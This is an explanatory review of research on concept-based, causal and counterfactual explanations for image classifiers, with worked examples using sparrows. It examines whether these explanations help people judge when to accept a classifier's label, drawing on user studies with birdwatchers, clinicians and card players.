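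Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about example images, which 11 of the 51 studies used. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, 10 clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the system. These are the two studies that found that clinicians dealt better with the AI's errors.

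Both studies are small, and both tested systems designed to make clinicians weigh alternatives. Participants in the bird experiments instead saw pictures that mostly supported the AI's suggestion. A study of six clinicians had a result closer to that of the bird experiments. Its explanations, which used prototypes and scores for visible features, made the clinicians more confident in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

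## Concept-based explanations and their effect on reliance

Concept-based explanations name the features behind a classifier's label, while a heatmap only shows where those features are in the image. Researchers produce concept-based explanations either by testing whether a trained classifier represents a concept, or by building a classifier that must compute the concepts before it can give a label.

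### Finding a concept in a finished classifier

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known search method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's label "zebra". She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs them through the network, and records each picture's activations, the list of numbers it produces at a chosen layer. Treating each list as the coordinates of a point, she trains a simple classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

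TCAV measures how the zebra score changes when the activations of a zebra photograph move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = images of the class with S(x) above zero ÷ all images of the class

Here a(x) is the list of activations for image x, h computes the class score from them, ∇h is the gradient of that score, and v is the concept vector, scaled to a length of 1. In a layer with only two activations, v might be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph (0.5, −0.1). S is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.22, so a little more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of S counts, so a concept that slightly raises the score of every photograph gets a higher TCAV score than one that greatly raises the score of only 70% of them.

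Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they found that the concept "red" mattered to the label "fire engine" and the concept "female" to "apron". The method doesn't require retraining the network, and 30 pictures from a search engine were sometimes enough to define a concept.

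But a TCAV score describes a whole class. A birdwatcher could learn from it that streaks generally raise the network's score for Baird's Sparrow, but not whether the network detected streaks on the bird in her photograph. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, add that a high TCAV score shows only that a concept is related to the label. The most important concept may be one that nobody thought to test. The paper also describes a completeness score, which subtracts chance accuracy from both the full network's accuracy and that of the best predictor using only the concepts, then divides the predictor's result by the network's. If the network is right 80% of the time on a two-label task and the concept-only predictor is right 65% of the time, completeness is (65 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50), or 0.5.

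### What the TCAV experiment tested

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues also ran an experiment with people, but it tested heatmaps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption at the bottom. For one network the caption always named the right class, while for others random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. A network could learn from the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy would stay high only if the network had relied on the picture.

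Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged one of two networks. In each of six tasks, they looked at four images with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The heatmaps came from two methods, and whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

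TCAV scores closely matched the results of the test without captions, but this compared two computations, and the 2017 paper describes no condition in which participants saw TCAV scores. According to the later chapter by Yeh and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original paper, participants given TCAV scores were "almost always able to predict the correct model source". The chapter cites the 2017 paper for this result, but the paper doesn't report it. The chapter also describes one network as relying on the caption and the other on the picture, whereas in the original both relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs. The experiment is therefore evidence against two kinds of heatmap, but it doesn't show whether TCAV scores would have helped anyone.

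### Building the concepts into the classifier

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, works in two steps. One part of the model, g, turns the image x into a list of concept values, and another part, f, computes the label from that list alone:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Because f never receives the image, a user can change a concept value and see what label the model would then give. The table shows how this works for a photograph of a Savannah Sparrow. Its numbers are invented, but the species, concepts and rules come from a system that Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* f multiplies each concept's value, which ranges from −1 (absent) to +1 (present), by a fixed weight and adds the results. It predicts Savannah Sparrow if the total is positive and Le Conte's Sparrow if it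 is negative.

| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −0.8 | −1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Plain sides | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Crested head | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| White throat | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Striped chest | −0.9 | 2.0 | −1.8 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | −0.3 | 3.5 |

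The model does not detect the stripes on the bird's chest, so the total is −0.3 and the model labels the bird a Le Conte's Sparrow, with a probability of 57%. The user sees the stripes and clicks on "striped chest", which sets the value to +1. The total rises to 3.5, and the label changes to Savannah Sparrow, with a probability of 97%.

A changed label does not prove that the first one was wrong. If the user had switched on "crested head" instead, the total would have risen to 0.6 and the label would also have changed, even if the bird had no crest. An edit is only as accurate as the user's judgment of which concepts are in the photograph. The interface also leaves out the numbers and shows each concept only as detected or not detected, so two photographs with the same detected concepts can have different labels, as the researchers warned participants.

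### How many concepts people can check

Koh and colleagues' bird model used 112 concepts, and some other methods use more than a thousand. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how many concepts people can handle. Their 125 participants looked at photographs of places, such as bedrooms, and marked which concepts on a list were present. With 8 concepts, people recognised 71.7% of the concepts present and took a median of 17.4 seconds. With 32 concepts, they recognised 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds.

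Participants also tried to work out which of four labels the classifier had given. The researchers added up the evidence for each label from the concepts a participant had marked, and the label with the highest total matched the classifier's about 64% of the time, whether the list had 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Another group, which saw ten example images for each label, was right 60.0% of the time and spent much less time on each picture. Individual scores varied so widely that this difference in accuracy means little. When participants were asked to weigh simplicity against how many predictions an explanation accounted for, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64.

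The experiment tested whether people could recognise concepts and predict the classifier's output, not whether they would accept its mistakes. It still shows a practical limit of concept-based explanations, which can expose an error only if the user checks the concept that is wrong.

### An experiment with two sparrows

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts for this reason. They recruited people in the UK through the online platform Prolific and analysed the answers of 342. Each person saw three example photographs of both species, then classified ten photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah Sparrows. Participants gave one answer per photograph and never learned whether it was right. The model labelled eight of the ten correctly, so anyone who always copied it would have scored 80%.

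One group worked without help, one saw only the model's label, one saw the label and concepts, and one saw the label and concepts they could edit. The table gives each group's accuracy. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns and could be off by four or five points because of rounding. The d′ values are also calculated. The group without help never saw the model's labels, so its d′ shows how well people's own knowledge would have separated correct labels from wrong ones.

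| Help | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% | 1.1 |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% | 1.2 |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% | 1.3 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Label and editable concepts, only people who edited | 86% | 91% | 65% | 1.7 |

Both concept groups did significantly better than people without help, and the label-only group did not. However, the concept groups scored only three and four points higher than the label-only group, and neither difference was statistically significant, so the results do not show that the concepts were responsible for the improvement.

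Even the gain over people without help may not come from the model's concepts. The instructions for the concept groups defined all six features and stated which species each one indicated, but the other groups received no such list. The list alone might have helped the concept groups do better.

All three kinds of help made people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, people with any kind of help seem to have done worse than people without it. The largest gap was between people with no help, who were about 69% accurate, and people shown concepts they could not edit, who were about 50% accurate. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Each person saw only two wrong labels, so these figures are imprecise, but there is no sign that displaying the concepts protected people from the model's errors.

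The groups also lost very different numbers of people before the analysis. Of 551 recruits, 196 failed an attention check, including 130 in the group without help but only nine in the group with editable concepts. Bogani and colleagues suspect that people without help were not used to reading text on the screen and overlooked the instructions in the checks. The remaining members of that group were therefore more heavily selected, which may have made the benefit of the concepts look smaller than it was. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but analysing only those 400 did not change the results.

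### Leaving out the people who never edited

Of the 86 people who could edit concepts, 30 (35%) never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy from 83% to 86% and made its advantage over the label-only group only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

This comparison is weaker than the original. Random assignment makes groups comparable, but excluding people because of what they did afterwards can undo that. Those who never clicked on a concept may have been less interested or less careful, and the rounded figures imply that they scored about 77%. The label-only group probably included similar people, but they had nothing to click on, so they couldn't be identified and excluded.

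Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because leaving out the same kind of people did not improve accuracy as much in their other experiment, on emails. But leaving them out raised the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts in both experiments, from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of people without help in the bird task and from 1.65 to 2.04 times in the email task. The increase in the email task was too small to make the advantage over the label-only group significant, but it is consistent with self-selection in both experiments.

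The rise from 83% to 86% came more from correct labels than from wrong ones, although the researchers attribute it mainly to greater resistance to the model's errors. Accuracy rose by five points on wrong labels and only two on correct ones, but there were four times as many correct labels, so the gain on wrong labels added about 1 point to overall accuracy and the gain on correct labels added about 1.6. After the exclusion, people who edited did significantly better than the label-only group when the model was right, but not when it was wrong.

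People used the editing sensibly, changing 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. They were correct about 88% of the photographs on which they edited something and 79% of the others. Editing may not have caused the better answers, because people chose where to edit and may have done so when the bird's features were easy to see. But the difference fits the idea that comparing each concept with the photograph helps, and that people who never clicked may have skipped this step.

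The results of the email task were almost the opposite. In that task, 363 people judged whether messages were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the label only and 83% in both concept groups, again not a significant difference between the concept groups and the label-only group. But when the model was wrong, people who saw concepts they could not edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label, a significant difference. Being able to edit the concepts brought no further benefit. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to see, as in the bird task, but the only significant improvement on the model's errors came in the email task, which was familiar and had vaguer concepts.

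### Card players and skin specialists

An earlier study also found more benefit from seeing concepts than from editing them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. The model used pictures of the cards to work out concepts, such as the total value of the player's hand, and then suggested a move. Some people used an accurate version and others a version that misread some cards.

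Seeing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the other model. The combined improvement was significant only in a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect in only one direction, and each group had just 13 people. Being able to edit the concepts brought no significant improvement. Of the 52 people who could edit them, 23 did. These 23 became more likely to agree with the model but not significantly more likely to make the right move, which Furby and colleagues describe as a possible sign of overtrust.

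The researchers also asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to distinguish melanoma from a harmless growth in ten photographs. The model was right about seven. The doctors agreed with its original label 81.8% of the time when they edited none of the concepts and 65.6% of the time when they edited some. Furby and colleagues read this as better-calibrated trust, but doctors may have edited the concepts when they already doubted the label. Those who edited were right 78.6% of the time, and those who did not were right 78.0% of the time. No group saw only the label, so the experiment cannot show whether the concepts helped.

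In both tasks, people's edits often made the list of concepts more accurate without making the label more accurate. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 edits changed the label. This is probably because f weights the concepts differently than a person would, so a doctor may correct a feature she considers decisive and find that it barely affects the label. Furby and colleagues also cite two studies, one by Sixt and colleagues, in which concept explanations did poorly at helping people discover a model's biases or predict its labels.

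A larger medical study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), used explanations much closer to the way specialists reason. Its system looks for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The clinician sees the name of each feature the system found and an outline of where it is in the image.

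The researchers tested it on 116 clinicians in three stages, and the table gives the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy for melanomas and accuracy for ordinary moles. Seven clinicians are missing from the figure for the unaided stage.

| Help | Balanced accuracy | Agreement with the system | Agreement when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 72.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
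| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 79.5% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis improved the clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation raised it by less than one more point, which could easily be chance. The clinicians became significantly more likely to agree with the system overall. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by nearly five points, though this was not statistically significant. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%.

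Trust therefore grew much more than accuracy. Chanda and colleagues present the increase in trust as a step towards using such systems in clinics. But trust became better calibrated only if it rose more for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones, and their overall averages do not show whether it did. Every clinician also went through the stages in the same order. By the last stage, they had more practice with the system and also saw how certain it was about each diagnosis, so the explanations may not account for the whole change.

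More experienced clinicians gained slightly more from the explanations. Clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope, the magnifier that produced these images, were the most accurate group when shown only the diagnosis, but their accuracy fell the most when the explanations were added. An explanation that names a feature may be of little use to someone who cannot judge whether that feature is present.

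### When the named concept is not what the model detected

A concept bottleneck model always computes its label from the concept values, but the value for "striped breast" is not guaranteed to come from stripes on the breast. The concept predictor g is usually a neural network, as hard to inspect as any other. The training data can make this worse, as in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. People assigned most of its concepts to whole species, so a photograph of a bird from behind can carry the label "striped breast". A model trained on such photographs may learn to infer the breast pattern from the bird's back.

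The system that Bogani and colleagues tested has a clearer mismatch, because they renamed several concepts to make them easier to understand. The detector that participants saw as "crested head" was trained on photographs labelled "brown crown", and the "warm-coloured eyebrow" detector was trained on labels for the colour of the nape, the back of the neck. A participant who looked for a crest was therefore checking for something the detector had not learned to find.

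Some of the detectors were also weak. The reported error rates imply that the model detected stripes in about 54 of 59 test photographs, although only 30 had the label "striped breast". The researchers chose clearer photographs for the experiment, and by their count the model got at most two of the six concepts wrong in any of them.

Even these few errors may have affected reliance. When the label was correct, people who could not edit the concepts seemed less likely to accept it with each additional concept error. People who could edit the concepts showed no such decline. The trends in the two groups differed significantly, though neither was significant by itself. If the effect is real, a wrong concept can lead people to reject a correct label, and letting them correct the concept may prevent this.

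Ramaswamy and colleagues found evidence of a more general mismatch. They scored how easily a model can learn to recognise something, and the median score was 2.3% for the concepts in CUB and 65.9% for the bird species. The same was true of places. An explanation for "bathroom" listed toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. It is therefore doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first finding a toilet, even though the explanation would seem sensible to a person.

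When a method adds concepts to an already trained classifier, its explanation also depends on which labelled pictures the researcher uses to look for those concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a network's label "hockey arena" by concepts that included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when they used one collection of pictures, but by "plaything" and "road" when they used another. Similarly, the directions that TCAV found for the same concept in the two collections were almost unrelated. A user who saw only the first explanation would have little reason to doubt it.

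A user who checks the model's concepts and finds a false one may have a reason to reject the label. But if the label is wrong and the concepts fit both the bird in the photograph and the species the model named, checking them gives her no reason to reject it. She also cannot edit the list of concepts to add the feature that distinguishes the two species, such as a Chipping Sparrow's rust-coloured cap, if the model has no concept for it.

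## Causal and counterfactual explanations and their effect on reliance

Editing a concept bottleneck model changes the model's description of a photograph, whereas a causal explanation usually involves changing the photograph itself. Someone covers, repaints or replaces part of it, runs the classifier again and reports what happens to the label. Researchers call such a change an intervention. Interventions can separate the features the classifier uses from those that merely appear alongside them. If most photographs of Baird's Sparrow show both a streaked breast and long grass, changing one and keeping the other can reveal which of them produces the label.

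### Sufficient and necessary pixels

Occlusion heatmaps also use interventions, but they measure changes in the score. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, look for sets of pixels that determine the label. They mask pixels by replacing them with a preset value. A sufficient set produces the original label even when every other pixel is masked. A necessary set changes the label when it alone is masked. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within them would have the same effect.

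Suppose a simple classifier decides whether a photograph shows a Baird's Sparrow or a Chipping Sparrow by adding up points from three patches. It answers "Baird's Sparrow" if the total is above zero and "Chipping Sparrow" otherwise. The bird in the photograph is a Chipping Sparrow. The breast, where a shadow resembles streaks, adds 3 points, and the twig under the bird adds 2. The head, with its rust-coloured cap, subtracts 4.

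| Visible patches | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Chipping Sparrow |
| Breast | 3 | Baird's Sparrow |
| Twig | 2 | Baird's Sparrow |
| Head | −4 | Chipping Sparrow |
| Breast and twig | 5 | Baird's Sparrow |
| Breast and head | −1 | Chipping Sparrow |
| Twig and head | −2 | Chipping Sparrow |
| All three | 1 | Baird's Sparrow |

The breast alone is sufficient for the wrong label, and so is the twig alone. Each is also necessary, because masking either one in the full photograph changes the label to Chipping Sparrow. The head is neither sufficient nor necessary for the wrong label. A user who sees only the breast patch has a true explanation of the label but does not learn that the twig also mattered, or that the cap was strong evidence for another species.

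In this example, the breast alone is sufficient, but also revealing the head changes the label. Kelly and Chockler show that real classifiers behave the same way. The network ResNet50 labelled one photograph "ladybug" with 46% confidence. A small set of the photograph's pixels was enough to produce that label, but adding a few more changed it to "eft", a young newt.

The size of the explanation also depends heavily on the definition. The same network labelled another photograph "washbasin" with 60% confidence. A very small set of pixels was sufficient for the label, though with only 4% confidence. A larger set, both sufficient and necessary, gave about 76% confidence, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". To match the original 60% confidence, the explanation had to include 82% of the image.

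Kelly and Chockler do not suggest that such explanations are easier to interpret, since a classifier may use cues that people don't recognise. The choice of mask can also affect the result, so their stricter definition requires the classifier to give a sufficient set of pixels the same label under several kinds of masking, which can include placing the pixels over another image.

### Why the smallest change may be invisible

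A counterfactual image shows the smallest plausible change that would produce a different label. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe the best-known way to search for one, which Wachter and colleagues introduced. A computer adjusts the pixels to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(b(I′) − p)² + λ Σ |I − I′|

I is the original image, I′ is the altered one, b(I′) is the probability that the classifier gives the other label for the altered image, and p is the target for that probability. The sum is the total change across all pixels, and λ sets its weight. If the target is 0.9 and the original probability is 0.1, the quantity starts at 0.64. A change that raises the probability to 0.8 reduces the first term to 0.01, so it lowers the quantity overall if λ times the total change is less than 0.63.

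This formula doesn't require the change to be visible or to make sense. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose Chipping Sparrow scores 3 points below Baird's Sparrow, and moving any one of these numbers by one step narrows the gap by 0.00002. Moving them all by one step closes the gap, and nobody could see the difference. The formula favours changing fewer numbers by larger amounts, but that may only produce some odd pixels rather than a rust-coloured cap.

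Such a picture is like the adversarial images in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. It accurately shows a change that alters the label, but the user does not learn anything to look for on a bird.

Researchers therefore limit the search to plausible changes. Delaney and colleagues describe methods that penalise pictures unlike the training data, move the picture towards typical examples of the other label, or search only among pictures an image generator can produce. These limits can make the search harder. In an earlier test on handwritten digits, a method using an image generator found no counterfactual in 22% of cases.

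In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) take the change from a second photograph that already has the other label, so they don't have to invent pixels. Their method divides the network's feature maps for both photographs into cells. It tries replacing each cell from the first photograph with each cell from the second, keeps the replacement that most raises the score for the other label, and repeats this until the label changes. The user then sees both photographs with the matching regions marked. For a Crested Auklet and a Red-faced Cormorant, the method marked the beaks. An ordinary heatmap might also have highlighted the crown and neck, which wouldn't necessarily explain why the classifier chose one bird over the other.

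### Interventions on concepts

Other methods change a named feature instead of a set of pixels. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property*, Penzel (2026) uses image-editing models to alter one property of a picture step by step and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. One application was to skin lesion classifiers.

*CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) estimates the effects of concepts without editing any images. The system first makes heatmaps, and crowd workers name the objects, colours and shapes in the highlighted areas. It then draws a causal graph, a diagram of arrows from causes to effects. One way to draw it uses simple assumptions, such as that a spoon in the picture can affect the label both directly and through its colour. The system then uses regression to estimate how much each concept affects the label.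 These estimates let it answer questions such as whether a network would still label a room a kitchen if the room contained no chair.

To test the method, Biswas and colleagues trained networks on pictures of utensils with planted colour biases. Dinner cutlery, for example, was bronze on a black background. For one network, the five strongest concepts for dinner cutlery included light bronze (effect 0.74) and black (0.32). The other results were less clear. Tea spoons had a yellow background, but green had a slightly larger estimated effect than yellow. Fish slices had a green background, but green was not among their five strongest concepts.

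CHIME's interventions are calculations on the workers' descriptions, so their accuracy is limited by the quality of the descriptions and the graph. In one case, two ways of drawing the graph produced similar concepts but in nearly the opposite order of importance. Repainting the background and rerunning the network would be a more direct test. Biswas and colleagues did not measure reliance either, since the 60 people they recruited only described images.

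### Causes of the label and causes in the world

Intervening on a photograph shows what causes the classifier's output, which may differ from what causes the attribute being classified. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, point out that the input image always causes the prediction but rarely causes the true attribute. A bird's species affects the colour of its cap, the cap affects the pixels, and the pixels affect the predicted label. Repainting the cap in the photograph can change the predicted label without changing the bird's species.

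Bjøru and colleagues measure causes of the label by their probability of sufficiency. For a rust-coloured cap and the label "Chipping Sparrow", this is:

P(label would be Chipping Sparrow if the cap were made rust-coloured | cap is not rust-coloured and label is not Chipping Sparrow)

Suppose that 100 photographs show birds without a rust-coloured cap, and the classifier labels none of them Chipping Sparrow. If giving each bird the cap would change 60 of the labels to Chipping Sparrow, the probability of sufficiency is 0.6.

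In this framework, changing a concept also changes anything that the concept causes. Bjøru and colleagues tested it on classifiers of celebrities' faces, where making a person older might also make their hair greyer. The explanation then depends on both the classifier and what the researcher assumes about how age affects hair. A user who doesn't know these assumptions may misread an accurate explanation.

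The word "counterfactual" can add to the confusion because it has two meanings. In research on explanations, it usually means a similar image with a different label. In research on causation, it means what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different, including any further effects of that change. An image generator that alters an image to change its label may meet only the first definition, because it can change several unrelated things at once.

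### Can people find a classifier's biases?

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether counterfactual images help people discover which image features a classifier uses. They created pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ mainly in the position of their legs. Body colour and block shape also partly predicted the type of animal, but background colour and posture did not.

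The researchers could change each attribute separately, so they knew what the trained network responded to. Changing the leg position altered 41.7% of the network's predictions, compared with 7.1% for body colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for background colour. Changing the background colour did not shift predictions in a consistent direction, so the researchers counted it as irrelevant.

The network could also run backwards, turning its internal features into a picture. In simplified form, its score and the altered features were:

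score = w · z + b

z′ = z + αw

Here z is the list of features, w lists their weights, b is a constant and α sets the size of the change. The score changes by α times w · w. If w is (2, 1), then w · w is 5, and an α of −1 lowers a score of 3 to −2, which changes the label. Running the network backwards from the changed features, z′, produces the counterfactual image.

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw series of pictures in which an animal gradually changed from one type to the other. A second group saw five concepts that a computer found in the network, each illustrated by pictures with highlighted regions. The third group, which got no special explanation, saw a grid of pictures arranged by the network's prediction and certainty. All groups saw the same number of images and judged whether each of five attributes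 was relevant to the network. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Attribute | Pictures and predictions | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Body colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who only compared pictures with predictions did far better than those who were shown concepts. The concept group did worse than guessing, because most of them called the background and posture relevant and the leg position, colour and shape irrelevant. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so a highlight could have meant that the animal's colour, shape or posture mattered. The concepts had no names and people had to interpret them for themselves, so the result may not apply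 to concepts described in words, such as "streaked breast".

On average, the counterfactual group did not score significantly higher than the group with only pictures and predictions. It did significantly better on leg position and body colour but significantly worse on the background, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned these separate comparisons. The exclusions may also have favoured the counterfactuals. The researchers removed people who seemed to have seriously misunderstood the task or who copied their answers, which excluded 18 of 80 people in the counterfactual group but only nine of 80 in the group with only pictures and predictions.

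Participants made errors about the background because the counterfactual images changed it slightly, by an average of 0.045 on a scale where leg position changed by 0.662. Of the participants who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant, while nine decided that the change was too subtle to matter. A user comparing two versions of a bird photograph could make the same mistake if the editing changed the light as well as the bird's cap. The counterfactual images also changed legs, colour and shape together, so they did not show how much each mattered by itself.

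### What raised the scores in the CX-ToM experiments

Akula and colleagues' paper on CX-ToM, the dialogue system that supplied the measures of justified trust, combines two separate experiments. The system's name refers to counterfactual explanations and "theory of mind", meaning an estimate of what the user already understands. The experiment with 120 people, which compared a dialogue to heatmaps, did not use counterfactuals. Akula, Liu and colleagues first reported it in *X-ToM* (2019), a paper on an earlier version of the system.

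In that version, the user sees a blurred photograph and has to work out, for example, whether a person is walking or running. She asks where particular body parts are, and the system answers by making small circular areas of the photograph clear. It chooses these areas based on its estimate of what she has already understood and on how it found each body part. It can find a part directly from the image, from smaller parts it has already found, or from the surrounding body.

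The 120 participants came from a university's pool of psychology volunteers and had no background in computer vision. One group had this dialogue, one saw only the system's answers, and one saw its answers with heatmaps. Participants then predicted which body parts the system would detect in new photographs. The dialogue group scored significantly higher on justified positive trust, justified negative trust and the combined measure that the researchers call "reliance". The heatmap group did no better than the group that saw only the answers.

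These gains cannot come from causal explanations, because the dialogue did not show how changing a photograph would change the system's answer. They could come from the questions people asked, the extra information they received, or both. The test may also have favoured the dialogue, because the test questions covered the three ways of finding body parts that the dialogue was designed to reveal. A heatmap would not have taught people to tell these apart.

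In a separate comparison, tailoring the dialogue to an estimate of the user's understanding made it shorter, reducing the average number of clear areas the system needed per photograph from 28 to 10.5. People solved the blurred photographs at similar rates, 81.3% with tailoring and 77.1% without it. The comparison did not measure whether tailoring helped people predict the system's behaviour.

Akula and colleagues tested counterfactuals in the other experiment. Their explanations, called fault-lines, show the fewest features that the system would have to add or remove to change the label. To change the label from goat to sheep, for example, it might add wool and remove the beard and horns. The system finds groups of similar image regions, uses TCAV to identify those that matter to each label, and searches for the smallest combination that changes the prediction. It changes the network's internal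 activations, so it does not produce an edited photograph.

The researchers recruited 150 people without a background in computer vision and 60 with one. They divided each set into 11 groups, with 12 non-experts or five experts in each. Participants studied 25 images with the network's labels, and all but one group also saw explanations. They then predicted the label the network would give to each of eight new images. The table shows the justified trust scores for some of the groups. Random guessing would have given a score of 6.6%.

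| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Swapped regions (Goyal and colleagues) | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines chosen to suit the user | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Choosing fault-lines to suit the user added only three points for non-experts and four for experts, so nearly all of the improvement over no explanation occurred without this tailoring. For non-experts, naming concepts with TCAV and showing counterfactual regions were about equally useful, and fault-lines, which combine the two, did better than either. This suggests that people benefit from learning both what would have to change and what it is called.

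But the experiment did not isolate the effect of counterfactuals. People also learn from fault-lines which other label the network was close to or how two categories differ. A list of ordinary differences between goats and sheep might have helped too. Akula and colleagues removed poor concepts and fault-lines by hand, which may have given their method an advantage. The groups were small, and no participant had to decide whether to accept a label.

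### How people would change the picture

Delaney and colleagues compared computer-generated counterfactuals with changes made by people. In two studies, they showed people handwritten digits and simple drawings that a classifier had mislabelled, and asked them to alter the pictures to explain the errors. They then ran several counterfactual methods on the same pictures.

People made meaningful changes that were larger than the minimum and brought the picture closer to a typical example of the other category. A computer method that minimises the change tends to stop as soon as the label changes, so its picture may still look much like the original or fall between the two categories.

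For the mislabelled sparrow, a person might draw a bright rust-coloured cap and a plain grey breast, even if a slightly redder cap would be enough to change the label. The person's version would be a better guide to what a Chipping Sparrow looks like, but the computer's would better show how close this photograph was to getting another label. A method that imitates people could therefore make explanations easier to understand while hiding how small a change the classifier needed. Delaney and colleagues studied which changes people make, so their results do not show which kind of picture would help a user reject a wrong label.

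Counterfactual methods have received little testing. In a survey by Keane and colleagues, only 36 of 127 papers on such methods tested them with users, and just 7% compared different methods. Many of those studies used tables of data instead of images, and some had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics.

### From understanding to reliance

Most studies of causal and counterfactual explanations of images measure what people understand about a classifier or learn from it. Goyal and colleagues, for example, found that people learned to distinguish bird species better when they saw counterfactual explanations as well as training examples. The learners named the birds themselves, so this result doesn't show whether the explanations affect people's decisions to accept a classifier's label.

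Knowing about a classifier's flaws may not change how people use it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants judged a model ready for use even when they knew it was biased. Partly because so many other things influence trust, the researchers chose to test whether people could find biases.

Furby and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring reliance on causal explanations, because people who edit a concept can see whether the label changes. Among card players who had the accurate model, nearly 75% of edits changed whether a concept was present. Furby and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to learn how the model worked, but the edits did not significantly improve the players' moves. The researchers also note that people have to think of useful changes and try them one by one, which may be impractical.

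A direct test would compare people who see counterfactual images, for both correct and wrong labels, with people who see only the label. The images may not improve reliance, because a small change can alter a correct label as well as a wrong one. Suppose the app shows that a slightly redder cap would have changed "Baird's Sparrow" to "Chipping Sparrow". A user whose photograph already shows a rust-coloured cap may realise that the classifier gave it too little weight, and reject the label. But if the bird is a Baird's Sparrow, a similar image might make her doubt a correct label. Tests of understanding do not measure how often each of these would happen.

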